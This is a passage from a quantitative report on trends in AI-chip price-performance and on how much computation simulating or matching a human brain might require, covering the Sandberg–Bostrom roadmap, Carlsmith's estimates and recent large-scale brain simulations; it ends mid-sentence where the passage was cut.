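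The GPU prices and speeds in that study came from Epoch AI, which had fitted a single trend to the 470 GPU models in its 2022 dataset. It found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years between 2006 and 2021, or grew tenfold every 8.2 years. Coyle and Hampton used much the same data but let the growth rate change in 2015. They found that a tenfold increase took seven years before that date and 12 after it. The slowdown is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the later period is about 9 to 20 years.

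More recent estimates show faster growth in speed per dollar. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Their speed per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31% for 32-bit. Epoch AI estimates 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, using a different method that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave that figure in November 2026.

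| Study | Chips and period | Speed measured | Yearly growth in speed per dollar | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Best-value GPUs, about 2011–2017 | 32-bit peak | 15–26% | 10–16 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–2022 | Benchmarks | 3% | 71 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015–2022 | 32-bit peak | 21% | 12 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 33% | 8.2 |
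| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit peak | 31% | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit peak | 41% | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Peak operations × bits | 49% | 5.8 |

The last row covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Speed per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. Such a short period, with one large change of chip generation, is weak evidence for what will happen over the next 20 years.

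### Why the estimates differ

A study that gives every GPU model equal weight counts a card that hardly anyone buys as much as one that fills data centers. Epoch AI's 2022 study found a doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month, though the difference between 2.07 years and the overall 2.46 years could be due to chance. The mix of CPUs and GPUs matters even more. Coyle and Hampton did not know how much work people did on each, so they tried several assumptions. The combined cost of computing after 2015 fell by 4% a year if GPUs reached a 5% share by the end of the period, and by 17% a year if they reached 50%.

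Weighting chips by spending solves this problem but makes the result depend on when buyers switch. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25% more speed at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, or about 8% a year. Nearly all the growth therefore came from buyers moving to newer chips. Google's TPU v6e, at the price Google pays for it, was the best value in the data at the end of 2025 and had been available for more than a year. Some buyers could not switch freely because of US export controls. In the first quarter of 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under those controls, although it offered about a third of the H100's speed per dollar.

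The choice of number format can change the result just as much. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal in which GPU speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI doubts the last figure because it rests on about nine data points, and found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends in its own data.

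Nvidia's advertising gives an extreme example. In 2024 the company reported a thousandfold gain in AI speed over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with the P100 to 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers with the B200. The B200 figure also counts a shortcut that doubles the rated speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. Removing the shortcut halves the gain, and converting from 4 bits to 16 divides it by about four. That leaves a gain of about 130 times, before accounting for the B200's higher price.

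The studies also differ in how they count matrix units, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Nvidia added these to its chips in 2017 and calls them Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the speed of the matrix units for any chip that has them. They argue that matrix units and ordinary cores compete for space on the chip and so belong in one series. Earlier work at Epoch AI kept the two apart, and found a rate of 30% a year for both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. A single series is reasonable for AI, which consists largely of matrix multiplication, but separate series are a better guide for programs that cannot use the matrix units.

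AI developers have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, and its price has fallen least. On Nvidia chips with few 64-bit circuits, 64-bit speed per dollar grew by 4.9% a year, a rate that doubles it in 14 years. Nvidia's best 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

Prices are the least certain part of the data. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their chips for lack of a price, because Nvidia rarely announces one and large customers negotiate their own. They used launch prices, which miss later discounts such as the H100's fall from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. They also did not adjust for inflation, as Epoch AI did. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's growth rate would be 45% instead of 49%, which is close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found at 16 bits.

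Some of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing growth in speed per dollar with a fall in price. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their results with a study by the economist Martin Baily and co-authors, in which the price of a given GPU speed fell by about 24% a year. A 24% fall in price means 32% more speed per dollar, which is almost exactly the growth Del Sozzo's group found at 32 bits. The match may be partly luck, because Baily's group also reports that speeds rose by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%, which would give only about 24% more speed per dollar.

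### Where a 37-fold gain came from

Comparing two chips shows how much of the improvement came from cheaper transistors. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, has about 15 billion transistors. The Blackwell Ultra chip in its GB300, from 2025, has 208 billion. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance for 5.5 times the price after inflation, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Performance here is again peak speed multiplied by the bits in each number. The gain is the product of two factors, transistors per dollar and performance per transistor:

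**37 ≈ 2.5 × 15**

The transistor count rose almost 14-fold, but the price rose too, so a dollar bought only 2.5 times as many transistors, an increase of about 10% a year. Performance per transistor rose 15-fold. Cheaper transistors account for only a quarter of the gain in performance per dollar, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two factors add up to the total.

Even that quarter is a poor guide to the cost of silicon. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of roughly $40,000 for each GB300 chip. At the 5 nm cost in the first table, its 208 billion transistors use about $480 of processed wafer, before allowing for defective chips. The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, testing, design and Nvidia's profit. A 10% rise in wafer prices would add about $50 to the cost of making the chip. In the short run, the price of computing depends far more on Nvidia's margin than on what TSMC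 charges for a transistor.

Shorter number formats are one of the three main sources of the 15-fold gain in performance per transistor. Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, which cancels the effect of shorter formats only if halving the bits doubles the speed. Designers can sometimes more than double the speed, because long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, so a multiplier shrinks faster than the numbers it handles. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, a close relative of the GB300, reaches 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Those speeds become 56,000 and 36,000 when multiplied by the bits, so only programs that can use 4-bit numbers benefit from a factor of about 1.6 in the measured performance.

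Clock speed contributes a similar amount. The two chips' rated speeds and core counts imply that the clock rose from about 1.3 to 1.9 billion cycles a second, a factor of 1.5. Dividing 15 by both factors leaves about 6, and most of that probably comes from the matrix units, which the P100 lacked.

Matrix units need fewer transistors than ordinary cores to fetch instructions and move numbers for the same amount of arithmetic. The first matrix units multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third grid in each clock cycle. This takes 64 multiplications, but the two multiplied grids hold only 32 numbers, each used four times. Separate multiplications would need 128 inputs and many more instructions. A matrix unit can therefore devote a larger share of its transistors to arithmetic. Later versions work on larger grids.

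Speed per dollar rose much less for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic done outside the matrix units, only about 1.5 times in nine years. The P100 performs about 9.5 trillion of these operations per second and the Blackwell Ultra about 80 trillion, which is 8.4 times the speed for 5.5 times the price. Speed per transistor fell by more than a third, because Nvidia devoted so much of the newer chip to other functions.

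The larger transistor count still depended on higher density. At the P100's density, 208 billion transistors would cover about 8,300 mm², or ten dies of the largest size the equipment can print. Nvidia fitted them onto two, so density rose at least 4.8-fold, while total area grew at most 2.8-fold. The number of transistors on a single die doubled about every 3.4 years over this period. Counting both dies as one chip shortens the doubling time to 2.5 years, which is still slower than Moore's law.

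Gains in density and design multiply each other, because a denser chip has room for more copies of a better circuit. But some design gains can happen only once. Nvidia has already introduced matrix units, and a four-bit number format can't get much shorter. For this reason, Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the recent rates of improvement will last, and they expect diminishing returns from shorter formats and from joining several dies together.

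### What $1 million of chips bought at the end of 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, in Epoch AI's estimate. Dividing by 16 converts this to operations on 16-bit numbers. For $1 million, the result is

**10^6 × 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 × 10^16 operations per second**

This is a peak speed, and it is slightly too high for 16-bit arithmetic, because GB300s made up just over half of the spending in that quarter and their rating includes the extra 4-bit speed. If the B300's figures apply to the GB300, the same money bought about 7 × 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits.

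The amount of computing power that $1 million buys varies several-fold with the choice of chip. It bought about 4 × 10^16 operations per second in H100s, and about 2 × 10^17 in TPU v6e chips at Google's own cost. These figures cover only the chips. Based on the cost shares for AI training given earlier, servers and networking would roughly double the cost.

The type of arithmetic matters more than the choice among these chips. A million dollars bought about 25 GB300 chips, which together perform only about 2 × 10^15 ordinary 32-bit operations per second, though consumer graphics cards offer much more of that arithmetic for the money. A brain model that could use the GB300s' 16-bit matrix units would run roughly 30 times as fast on them as one that needed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, if both programs reached the same fraction of peak speed.

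## How much computation would it take to simulate a human mind?

Published estimates range from about 10^13 operations per second to more than 10^25. Much of the spread arises because some estimate how much computing would be enough to do everything a human brain can do, while others estimate how much would reproduce a particular brain's workings, as whole brain emulation requires. Matching the brain's abilities probably takes far less computing, because a program can do that without copying how the brain works.

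A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a thin branch of the neuron to synapses, the junctions between neurons. There it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses in the brain. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists think learning and memory depend on these changes.

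### Matching what a brain can do

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue that does the first stage of visual processing. He took its function to be detecting edges and motion, which a computer could do with about 10^9 calculations per second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to estimate 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Grace (2015) converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical relationship between the two measures in real computers.

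Kurzweil instead based his estimate on the connections between neurons. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* used 10^16.

Joe Carlsmith made a more thorough attempt in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* summarizes his results. He estimates how much computing would be enough, given the right software, not the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have seen is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

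Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modeling the signals between cells. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. He thinks each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, spikes arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second across the brain. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each arrival:

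**10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, up to 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s**

Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Learning is a large source of uncertainty, but he thinks various models of it would fit in the same range. The low firing rate accounts for most of the difference from Kurzweil's estimate, which would fall to 10^14 calculations per second if each connection made one calculation per second.

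Carlsmith's functional method, a broader version of Moravec's, takes a part of the brain whose work computers can roughly do and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, about as much as Moravec allowed for the entire brain. The scaling factor is also uncertain, ranging from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up the neural networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, and scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his mechanistic estimate is too low, since the networks may use far more computation than the retina's job requires.

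The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules as heat, which is called the Landauer limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every operation in a program that matches the brain corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, the program needs at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit applies only to the brain's own computing. A simulation that tracks the brain's chemistry could need far more, because it would use many operations to model physical events that process no information. Carlsmith also briefly considers using the amount of communication in the brain as evidence of its capacity.

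Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In the full report, he asks readers to hold the numbers "lightly". Later writers have mostly used figures in the same range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 but warns that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. Both papers take their figures from earlier work, so they add little independent support.

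### Reproducing a brain's workings

For emulation, the usual starting point is a table in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It lists levels of detail, each of which includes everything in the coarser ones, and calculates the cost of each from three numbers:

**FLOP/s = entities × operations per entity per step × steps per second**

An entity is anything the model updates, such as a synapse or the concentration of a chemical in one part of a cell. A step is the interval between updates, which must be short enough to follow the fastest process in the model. Spike timing matters on a scale of about a millisecond, so a model of spikes needs 1,000 steps a second. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that includes them needs 10,000 steps a second.

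| Level of detail | What it adds | Entities | Operations per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s in the roadmap | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
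| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Protein complexes | How proteins are joined together | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where they are in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

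The roadmap gives no operation counts for two coarser levels, which represent whole brain regions or abstract mental functions, or for the most detailed level, a quantum simulation. All the figures are for a brain running in real time. A model running at a hundredth of normal speed would need a hundredth of the FLOP/s, but the same number of operations per simulated second. A convincing virtual environment for all the senses would add several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the spiking network needs.

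The units counted in the electrophysiology row of this table are compartments, the short pieces into which modelers divide a neuron to follow the voltage along its branches. They treat the voltage within each compartment as uniform and calculate the current between neighboring compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assume roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron.

### The spiking and electrophysiology figures by hand

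The roadmap also reproduces a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich of how much computation different neuron models require. An integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, takes five operations per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich's own model, which can produce a wider variety of firing patterns, takes 13. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the currents through ion channels, takes 1,200. These counts cover only the cell body, so simulating synapses and branches would take additional operations.

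| Part of the model | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons | 10^11 × 5 × 1,000 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich neurons | 10^11 × 13 × 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, one compartment each | 10^11 × 1,200 × 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, five compartments each | 5 × 10^11 × 1,200 × 1,000 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, 10,000 compartments each | 10^15 × 1,200 × 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
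| Synapses, updated every millisecond | 10^15 × 10 × 1,000 | 10^19 |
| Synapses, updated once per arriving spike | 10^15 × 10 × 1 | 10^16 |

Nearly all the computation in a spiking network goes into synapses. With simple neurons and synapses updated every millisecond, the neurons account for about 0.01% of the total. The roadmap's own inputs give a total of 10^19, ten times the published 10^18. The published figure would be right for 10^14 synapses, the low end of the current range, so either figure is defensible.

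The last row assumes that each neuron fires once a second and that the model can work out what happened at a synapse since the previous spike in a single calculation. This cuts the computation required a thousandfold without changing the biology in the model. Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 10^15 and the roadmap's 10^18 arises because he counted spikes arriving at synapses, while the roadmap counts every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith acknowledges that counting time steps could push his estimate above 10^17.

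In an electrophysiological simulation, the number of compartments per neuron has the largest effect on the computation required. Reducing it from 10,000 to five cuts the computation for the neurons by a factor of 2,000. The hand calculation gives about 10^21 FLOP/s, a tenth of the roadmap's figure. The roadmap's table lists 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which also gives 10^21. The total reaches 10^22 only if each of the ten time steps in a millisecond needs 1,000 operations.

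The metabolome figure of 10^25 looks too high for what that level represents. It includes 100 chemicals in each compartment, but it also assumes ten times as many compartments as the electrophysiology row, and the table doesn't explain why. With the same number of compartments, the total would be 10^24. The calculation also assumes that every concentration is updated 10,000 times a second, although chemical processes in neurons take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks. If 100 updates a second were also enough for the chemistry, the total would be about 10^22, no more than the roadmap's estimate for the electrical activity.

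### Newer counts for mouse and human

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two kinds of model. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed one has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. Simulating a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would take 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives the same totals.

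A caption in the report itself gives a much lower figure for the mouse, with 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron and around 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is 50 to 100 times less than the website's figure, though the memory estimates agree. At the caption's rate per neuron, a human brain would need 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure assumes synapses are updated only when spikes arrive, which the report estimates would reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, but the caption does not specify this. The roadmap's method gives an intermediate figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a spiking network, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human.

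Even for a model with a fixed level of detail, the same group's estimates differ by a factor of up to 100. But the group calls hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, not because of this spread. It cites the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which leaves out the single-molecule level. Neither of the group's two models is meant as an upper bound. Both omit long-term changes in synapses, so they could not form new memories. They also omit glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how groups of neurons respond. A highly detailed model might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five.

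The totals exclude the computation needed to set the model's parameters in the first place. Zanichelli and colleagues think this amount could be large, but found too little evidence to estimate it.

### Which level of detail is enough?

A coarse model can work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events below a certain size affect larger ones only in ways that a simple rule can summarize. Computers have this property because a program's behavior depends on whether each bit is 0 or 1, so someone emulating an old computer can ignore the exact currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies change large ones. If the brain resembled a turbulent fluid at every scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

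At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom polled invited experts on the level of detail they thought necessary. Most answers fell between a spiking network and the metabolome, which correspond to 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s in the roadmap's table. Two participants thought a coarser model might do. Two others suggested that some parts might need modeling down to protein complexes or their locations, at least at first. John Fiala, who had proposed the list of levels, thought a spiking network was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual, but he thought a full account of the brain's computation probably required the metabolome or finer. The poll was informal and is now almost twenty years old. It is reasonable evidence of what informed people found plausible, but it doesn't show which of them was right.

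The argument for simplified models is that a neuron affects the rest of the brain mainly through its spikes, and models that need little computation can reproduce many spiking patterns. In Izhikevich's comparison, his own model could show 21 biological features, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model could show 19 and needed about 90 times as much computation. The roadmap also cites a review which found that models with a few compartments can perform most computations known to be biologically relevant, possibly except for some in dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Real neurons are also somewhat random, so a model whose errors are smaller than that randomness would be hard to tell apart from the brain it copies.

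These savings may be smaller than they look. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Izhikevich's model behaves differently depending on the length of the time step, and that running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, as Hodgkin–Huxley does. It is also easier for a model to produce the right kinds of firing pattern than to respond correctly to every combination of inputs at thousands of synapses.

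The best-supported reason to simulate neurons in more detail is that signals combine in complicated ways in their dendrites. Sandberg and Bostrom describe parts of a single neuron acting like small neural networks. In 2020 Beniaguev and co-authors built a deep neural network that imitates one neuron, and Carlsmith notes that modeling every neuron this way could take around 10^21 FLOP/s. That is at least as much computation as giving each neuron 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments would take. But the estimate is based on one successful imitation, and a better-designed model might need much less computation.

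Memory is one reason to include chemistry in a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form lasting memories. Researchers have identified about 200 chemicals involved in changing synapses, and lasting changes also require genes to switch on. Many of these chemicals may perform the same few basic functions, in which case a handful of variables per synapse would be enough. If not, the model might have to represent the whole chemical network. Proteins can also exist in many modified forms, and if many of these mattered, a model might have to track individual molecules.

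Schons argues that any viable emulation must include certain non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in wiring, and adds that no existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues are less definite and list the importance of glia and neuromodulators among the field's open questions. The strongest claims concern structures smaller than cells. The roadmap lists one proposal that treats individual protein molecules as the brain's computing elements, which gives 10^23 FLOP/s, and another in which the microtubules inside cells switch every nanosecond, which gives 10^28 FLOP/s. Both proposals mainly count parts that might compute, which is poor evidence that the brain's behavior depends on each of them.

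A mechanism can also be essential without adding much to the cost. Carlsmith argues that signals other than ordinary spikes are mostly slower, less precise in space or less common, so including them should not raise the total much. Some rough numbers show where this works. Suppose a model divides the brain into cubes ten micrometers wide, about 1.4 × 10^12 of them, and updates 100 chemicals in each cube 100 times a second, with ten operations per update. (The roadmap prints 1.4 × 10^18 cubes, which is the number for cubes a hundred times narrower.) The cost is

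**1.4 × 10^12 × 100 × 100 × 10 = 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s**

or about a seventh of the roadmap's spiking network. If the model instead has to track the same 100 chemicals separately inside each of 10^15 synapses, the cost rises to 10^20, or 100 times the spiking network. Neuromodulators that spread through the tissue are therefore affordable on these assumptions, but detailed chemistry inside every synapse is not.

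The answer may also depend on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a generic model, which shows the full range of normal human behavior and learning, from a model of a particular person, which has most of that person's memories and skills. A generic model could replace a complicated biological process with any rule that works about as well, but a model of a particular person has to preserve whatever physical details store the memories, and some of those details may be chemical. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

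### How better models could lower the requirement

Several factors in these calculations depend on modelers' choices, so the number of operations could fall substantially without any change in hardware. The largest reduction is likely to come from updating synapses only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this event-driven approach to reduce the computation needed to emulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, because synapses account for most of it. The approach works poorly for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously, but a model can update neurons at every time step and still update synapses only when spikes arrive. The reduction is smaller in densely connected networks with high firing rates, where keeping track of events itself takes a lot of computation. So far, few simulation programs that run on graphics processors support the approach.

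Modelers could also use different time steps for fast and slow processes, or give detailed branches only to the neurons that need them. The savings from these methods do not always multiply. For example, once event-driven updates have reduced the computation needed for synapses, neurons may account for most of what remains. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, suggest that neurons could come to require the most computation even without event-driven updates, as models add learning and realistic dendrites, although they call their view of the added computation speculative.

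Cutting the number of operations a hundredfold would lower the price of a simulation as much as about 12 years of growth in speed per dollar at 49% a year. But researchers first have to discover which details they can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a small model at the finest practical resolution and simplifying it until its behavior noticeably changes. They therefore expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, so the first human emulation could cost far more to run than those that follow. The same research could also raise the computing requirement, if researchers find that the chemistry inside synapses matters.

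Memory would be harder to reduce. An event-driven model does less arithmetic, but it must still store the state of every synapse between spikes. At the roadmap's eight bytes per synapse, 10^15 synapses take up 8,000 terabytes, however rarely they are updated. Modeling fewer synapses or storing fewer bytes for each would reduce that figure, but only in proportion. Each thousandfold cut in operations therefore raises the memory needed per FLOP/s roughly a thousandfold.

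## Does progress in AI chips make brain simulation cheaper too?

Progress in AI chips does make brain simulation cheaper, but much less than the price trends for those chips suggest. AI chips have improved fastest at multiplying large grids of low-precision numbers, and a model built from spiking neurons does little of that. The model's size and speed depend mainly on how much data the machine can store and how quickly it can move that data. On Nvidia's data-center chips, a dollar bought 41% more 16-bit arithmetic each year from 2007 to 2025, but only 9% more memory. In 2026, a human-scale simulation with 100 trillion synapses used about 1% of its supercomputer's rated arithmetic speed.

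### Why a spiking model leaves most of the arithmetic idle

Matrix units are fast because they use each number in a grid many times. A modeler could write a brain's synapses as a grid, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one. For 86 billion neurons, the grid would have 7.4 × 10^21 entries. With 100 trillion synapses, only one entry in 74 million would be nonzero. Nvidia's shortcut for zeros doesn't help much, because it at most doubles the speed, however many zeros there are. Simulators therefore store only the synapses that exist, in long lists.

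Most of those synapses are idle at any given moment. If each neuron fires seven times a second and the model advances in steps of a millisecond, only 0.7% of neurons fire in each step. An event-driven program skips the others. For each spike, it looks up the sending neuron's synapses, reads the target, strength and delay of each one, and adds the strength to a running total for the target neuron. One neuron's synapses can sit side by side in memory, but their targets are scattered. Processors fetch memory in blocks, so they load many numbers they never use. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect from fetching synapses ahead of time. Fetching one synapse ahead worked best, and fetching further ahead was slower because the program often didn't need the extra data.

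Each synapse also brings very little arithmetic with it. Feng's group used LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen made up of thousands of separate computers, called nodes. One node can perform 120.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second and read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its fastest memory, so it needs about 15 operations per byte to stay busy. Suppose a synapse takes up eight bytes, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, and an arriving spike requires one multiplication and one addition. Then, for this part of the work,

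**share of peak speed ≤ (2 operations ÷ 8 bytes) ÷ (15 operations per byte) ≈ 1.7%**

even if the memory runs at full speed and no read is wasted.

Measurements on GPUs suggest the real figure can be far lower. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for each part of a simulation on GPUs with a peak speed of about 9 trillion operations a second. Each GPU apparently updated its neurons' voltages at about 50 billion operations a second and calculated synaptic currents at 150 billion. It handled arriving spikes at only 2 to 5 billion, or about 0.05% of peak at best. These GPUs can read a trillion bytes a second, which would support 250 billion operations a second if every eight bytes read allowed two operations. Doing so little arithmetic per byte therefore explains only part of the loss, and scattered memory access probably explains much of the rest.

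Spikes must also travel between nodes, in tiny messages. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, these messages averaged 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. A 357-byte message uses about 4% of a link's capacity. Each node ran 16 copies of the program, and each copy sent messages to about 19,000 others on average. The brain's long-range wiring makes this worse. Lu and colleagues built an artificial brain in which each voxel, a three-millimeter cube of tissue, connected only to two neighbors. It ran much faster than a model with realistic wiring, although both had the same number of neurons and inputs per neuron.

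### What the largest simulations achieved

In 2025, a team led by researchers in Seattle and Tokyo simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 brain regions, according to the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data. Each neuron is divided into hundreds of compartments, and the computer took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, GeekWire (2025) reported. The simulation program, Neulite, uses a "perisomatic" neuron model, according to its website. Such models put the active ion channels near the cell body and treat the branches as passive cables, so the run left out much of the complex signaling in dendrites that detailed models are meant to capture.

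Feng and colleagues report that this run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and reached an estimated 7.31 PFlop/s (1 PFlop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). The whole machine scores 442 PFlop/s on the dense-arithmetic benchmark used to rank supercomputers. The simulation reached about 1.8% of that speed, after scaling the benchmark score to the nodes in use, even though detailed neurons need far more arithmetic than simple ones. If both figures describe the same run, it performed up to 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron for each simulated second. The earlier hand calculation would give about 10^9 or less for a neuron with hundreds of compartments, so working programs may need many more operations than such calculations suggest.

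The first of the two human-scale simulations used much simpler neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes how a group at Fudan University in Shanghai ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about seven times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times a second and 119 seconds at 30. Extending a straight line through these results to zero spikes gives almost 50 seconds. At low firing rates, the machine therefore seems to spend most of its time on work it repeats at every step, such as updating neurons and waiting for the slowest GPU.

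This group did not report an overall speed, but we can estimate it roughly. If each neuron takes 5 to 30 operations per millisecond and each arriving spike takes two, one simulated second takes about 1 to 3 × 10^15 operations. Doing these in 65 seconds uses 0.01–0.04% of the GPUs' combined peak of 126 PFlop/s. The group needed so many GPUs for their memory, which limited how many neurons fitted on each one. Together the GPUs hold 224 terabytes, less than five bytes per synapse.

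Wang and Aimone note that this simulation used about a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine, which can perform 10^18 operations a second. They infer that today's largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse in a human brain. But the tenth is a rated speed, and the simulation left almost all of it unused, so it is weak evidence for their conclusion. Memory capacity is better evidence, because 10^15 synapses at five bytes each would take up 5,000 terabytes, and the part of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used has about 10,600.

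Their simulator, CerebroSim, ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes and sustained 24.44 PFlop/s. Its share of peak speed was

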